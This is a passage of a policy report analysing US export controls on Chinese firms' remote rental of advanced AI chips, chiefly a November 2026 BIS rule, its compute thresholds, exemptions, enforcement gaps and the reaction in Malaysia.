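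The act could restrict rentals only after the Secretary made the finding of serious risk and BIS wrote rules specifying which chips, customers and amounts of computing needed a license. The bill sets no deadline for either step. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about rules it planned to issue, but would not need their approval. BIS has since used its existing powers to regulate large rentals abroad, so the main power the act could still add is authority over data centers in the United States.

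### The case for licensing

Supporters first argue that the rules for renting chips should match the rules for buying them. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." A model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on chips the developer owns.

The best reply is Egan and Heim's point that a provider can suspend a customer's access, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip. The power to suspend access matters a great deal when a company needs chips every day to run its models for users. It matters less for training, because the customer can download the finished model and keep it after the lease ends.

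A second argument concerns the military. Tan notes that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips in projects on automated targeting. Rented computing is good enough for analyzing intelligence or training the models that an autonomous weapon later runs, though the weapon itself needs its own hardware. But the renters that journalists have identified are mainly commercial companies, and they have mostly used the chips for ordinary business. Tan also reports an argument that individual rentals are too small to matter, with INF Tech's 2,300 chips as the example. That is one of the smallest known deals, and Tencent's contract in Japan is more than six times as large.

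Licensing could also give Washington something to bargain with, even if BIS never used its power to restrict rentals. In 2025 the Trump administration secured access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending new export controls. Tan explains that renting weakens this kind of leverage, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions for chips its firms can already use remotely.

Opponents can point to the same episode. China had responded to those export controls with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and it could respond the same way to a restriction on rentals. It still makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

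American AI developers have a commercial interest too. If Chinese competitors can rent the best chips, they may catch up sooner and sell their models for less. Nvidia argues that foreign developers who use its chips become dependent on American technology. Both effects are plausible, but dependence on Nvidia mainly benefits Nvidia and does little for an American company that loses customers to a cheaper Chinese model.

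### The case for leaving access open and watching it

The strongest reason to allow rentals is that the US government could use them to see what Chinese developers are doing. American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they technically could.

But this works best inside the United States, and Tan suspects that Chinese companies rent elsewhere for exactly this reason. The argument is attractive because it combines open access with monitoring, but the government never put the proposed reporting system in place. Before November 2026, it left access open without requiring anyone to monitor it. Intelligence agencies may have learned a good deal anyway, but there is no public evidence to judge by.

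Some opponents of immediate controls would rather save them for an emergency. They argue that Washington could quickly cut off rented computing if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once, and that doing so early would give China more time to prepare. This assumes that a later cutoff would still be effective. China is already pressing its technology companies to use domestic chips, and Chinese firms would keep any models they trained before the cutoff. Waiting makes more sense the more slowly Chinese chips improve.

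US cloud companies also have money at stake. They are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity. If Chinese firms had to leave, other customers would probably take some of it, though perhaps not at the same price. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could lead foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips instead, and that their host countries might then adopt Chinese technical standards as well. For now, a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export limits how many they could buy.

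Host governments also object that a US license requirement would let Washington decide which customers a Malaysian company may serve from a data center in Malaysia, and that Malaysia would lose some of the revenue. Washington can reply that it already controls where American chips go, but controlling who logs in to them would extend that power considerably. The extension would be easier to defend if other governments had agreed to similar rules, as Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended for the AI reports.

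Licensing rentals requires many of the same checks as watching them, because a provider cannot seek a license for a Chinese customer it has mistaken for a Singaporean one. Customers can hide behind shell companies, disguise their internet addresses or split a large training run among several data centers. According to Tan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that enforcing the hardware rules alone strains BIS's resources, so most of the checking would fall to the providers. He suggests starting with strict identity checks on customers linked to the Entity List, auditing renters only when they exceed a set amount of computing, and reviewing license applications only for clusters large enough to train a leading model.

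## What does the November 2026 rule restrict, and can it be enforced?

Since November 19, 2026, anyone supplying controlled chips to a data center abroad has needed a US license if they know the data center will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is likely to work best when the customer is openly Chinese and the provider wants to keep buying American chips. It will be harder to enforce when customers conceal who owns them, and it does not apply to rentals inside the United States.

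### How the rule came about

The Commerce Department had written and shelved earlier restrictions, including one on sales to Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. The issue became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a White House official accused the company of using Nvidia chips in Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips, even though the rentals were legal. They also listed the countries with black markets in smuggled chips.

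In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had obstructed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on November 16, four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

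TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and then asks other agencies for comments. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that the press release showed Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". President Trump was more forgiving, suggesting that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

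The text is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Following an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, the rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so an "advanced SI model" is an advanced AI model.

### A control on supplying chips

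The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the supply of chips to data centers. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that meets the headquarters test for China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

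Supplying a chip means moving goods, which BIS already had the power to control. BIS could therefore rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, without waiting for the Senate to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

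The export rules count awareness of a high probability that something is true as "knowledge", so a seller cannot ignore obvious signs that a data center serves Chinese customers. Sellers and data centers are also expected to carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers. But a seller is judged on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If Nvidia sold chips to a Malaysian provider that later and unexpectedly took on a Chinese tenant, Nvidia would probably not have broken the rule. The provider would then need the license, because the rule also covers changes of use after delivery.

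Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not get around the restriction. The export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but the law firm Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption is unavailable when a company knows about the prohibited use.

The Shanghai company that wanted 1,000 H100s would now face these rules:

| Situation | License needed? | Who would need it |
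|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian provider buys new chips to rent to the company | Yes | Whoever supplies the chips |
| The provider bought the chips for other customers and now rents them to the company | Yes | The data center's owner or operator |
| The provider was already renting the chips to the company before the rule | Yes, within 90 days | The data center |
| The company rents chips in Virginia | No | Nobody, because there is no export |

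BIS has a fairly firm legal basis for controlling chips that a provider switches to a Chinese customer, because the export rules already treated a new use inside a foreign country as a transfer. Its basis is weaker for rentals that began before the rule, because a provider that keeps serving an existing customer neither moves the chips nor changes their use.

The rule gives such providers until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS's main sanction would be to cut off the provider's future chips. This is a serious threat to a company like Aolani, which is waiting for 22,000 more, but it matters much less to a provider that already has all the chips it wants.

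The rule allows rentals with a license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications case by case. Since January, BIS has treated applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China the same way, if they meet certain conditions (BIS, 2026). A Chinese company that wants to use H200s could therefore have a supplier apply to ship them to China, or have a data center abroad apply to rent them to it.

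### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The license requirement for data centers applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 reach the threshold. Renting that many B200s at the price Tencent agreed to pay in Japan would cost around $26 million.

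All the deals with a known number of chips are far above this:

| Renter and place | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | Over 2,000 B200 | 6 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | 7 |
| Tencent, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300 | At least 20 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200 | 45 |
| Alibaba, through Megaspeed | About 17,900 GB300 | At least 60 |

These figures assume that each customer's chips are in one data center or in linked ones, and that INF Tech's chips are as fast as B200s. The GB300 figures are minimums because they are based on the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, and its TPP may be higher at another bit length. The Alibaba row leaves out the H200 servers that Megaspeed's subsidiary also ordered.

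INF Tech's cluster is too small to train a leading model from scratch, but it is still well above the threshold. The rule therefore applies well beyond the handful of Chinese companies that train the largest models. BIS intended this at least in part, because it wants to limit the computing power available for running advanced models as well as training them.

A provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among connected buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts facilities together if they are "linked data centers", meaning they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat those sites as one, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

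It is less clear whether a data center must add together the computing power its Chinese customers rent. BIS describes the control as applying to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s in the same building, they would exceed the threshold together, but none would come close alone. The difference matters to providers with many small customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how the threshold and aggregation work.

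TPP also measures only speed, not how long a customer rents the chips, although a year's rental provides far more computing than a week's.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempted them because it does not consider them the same kind of threat to national security. The exemption comes with conditions, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

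ByteDance could benefit more than any other Chinese company. Recommendations are central to TikTok, and ByteDance booked its DayOne capacity for its video and e-commerce businesses. If it uses rented chips only to recommend videos and products, its providers may not need a license, regardless of how many chips they supply. They may need one for the chips on which ByteDance reportedly trains language models in Southeast Asia.

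The restriction on use will probably be the hardest part of the rule to enforce, because a chip that ranks videos can also train a chatbot. A provider can write the permitted use into the contract and ask for audits, but BIS can count the chips in a building much more easily than it can determine what they have been used to compute.

### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires licenses to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement has no threshold and does not depend on who rents the chips, so a Malaysian company needs a license even if all its customers are Malaysian. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

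Companies do not need these country licenses if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the chips' supplier reports the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. Oracle can therefore expand in Malaysia with less delay than a Singaporean competitor. But the exclusion covers only the country licenses. The data-center control still applies if Oracle's Malaysian data center rents more than the threshold to ByteDance for training language models.

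Japan and Norway are not on the list, so providers there need a license only if they serve Chinese customers above the threshold. This gives them an advantage over Southeast Asian companies in competing for other customers. The rest of the rule tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in certain countries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Who would catch a violation?

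Chinese companies can still rent any number of chips located in the United States without a license. This is the largest gap in the rule, and BIS has no power to close it. The risk of American surveillance may deter some companies, but one that mainly needs chips for a shopping assistant may accept that risk.

The first difficulty in enforcing the rule abroad is identifying the customer. The Next Web, drawing on documents that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that a Cayman Islands entity stood between Alibaba and the Singapore shell company that rented Megaspeed's chips. A provider that checked only the Singapore company's address would have seen a local customer.

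Using such a shell company does not avoid the rule, which applies based on the customer's ultimate parent and covers indirect access. But to apply the rule, a provider has to obtain ownership records from every company in the chain, and an intermediary that resells computing power may not want to reveal its customers. A provider should be able to get these records for a billion-dollar lease, but it will be harder for rentals just above the threshold, especially if a customer spreads its business among unconnected providers that do not share information.

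BIS has few people to check the providers' work. Enforcing the hardware rules already strained its resources, and it must now also process licenses for five more countries and for data centers worldwide. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, but the government did not blacklist the company until November 2026.

BIS also has to administer a policy that other departments wrote and that, if McGuire is right, its own leaders did not want. Because BIS decides applications case by case, its officials could apply the rule fairly strictly or fairly loosely without amending it.

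BIS can enforce the rule partly by threatening to cut off access to American chips. It can put data centers on the Entity List, and countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status under US export controls, which gives host governments a reason to police their own data centers.

Nvidia can also help, because it knows which data centers it supplies and can refuse to sell to them. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that by November 17 the company had warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. It had reportedly already told data center operators to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. A percentage limit is a poor guide to complying with the new rule,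 because a 49% share of a data center with 10,000 B200s would be nearly 15 times the threshold.

Nvidia also cannot fully control who buys its chips, since a company on its "no sell" list can still order them from a server maker, as Megaspeed's subsidiary did.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule also includes claims about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable" and advises data center operators to assess their enforcement risk. That assessment is urgent for providers that must apply for a license by February, because their applications will probably describe what they have already been doing for Chinese customers.

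Most of the public record favors the providers. BIS's 2009 letter and later statements left ordinary commercial rentals unregulated, and Wiley states without qualification that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the new rule. BIS calls the November restrictions "new", but also "a logical extension of existing controls".

BIS would have a stronger case against deals that resembled purchases, as Alibaba's heavily prepaid arrangement with Megaspeed did. If a Chinese customer paid for and controlled the machines, BIS could argue that the customer had received the chips and that the headquarters test applied. That argument would be much harder to make about an ordinary lease of a provider's own servers.

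### The first three weeks

The rule drew some support in Washington, where John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" on November 16 in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But the timing was delicate because Trump left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce, and Beijing had already objected to BIS's much narrower guidance in May.

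Malaysia began preparing before the rule came out. 박 reports that on November 12 the country said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the American measures would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers across Southeast Asia.

Investors seem to have agreed. On November 17, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to data centers, fell as much as 19%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

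The next day, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data center operators to comply. He said the rule would give investors "clear direction", but he planned to ask Washington how the licensing would work and how it would affect services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He wanted evidence before accepting that anyone in Malaysia had reexported chips illegally.

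Malaysia responded faster to the blacklisting of Megaspeed and six related companies. On November 24 its trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data center not to host, lease space to or serve them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that one of the three companies the United States had listed under Malaysia was Indonesian, and that the agency had no record of it operating in Malaysia.

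The rule is too recent to have shown up in Nvidia's sales, but it may already be affecting finance. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said projects could struggle to raise money if they depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project said up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said some operators had reserved electricity far ahead of demand, and half of that electricity was intended for Chinese clients.

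His estimate is one anonymous person's guess and may be too high. Other industry sources expected data centers with established customers and broader services to suffer less, and some Chinese demand comes from social media and shopping businesses that may qualify for the recommender exemption. Malaysia still has a lot of money at stake, since data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of all approved investment there in the first nine months of 2026.
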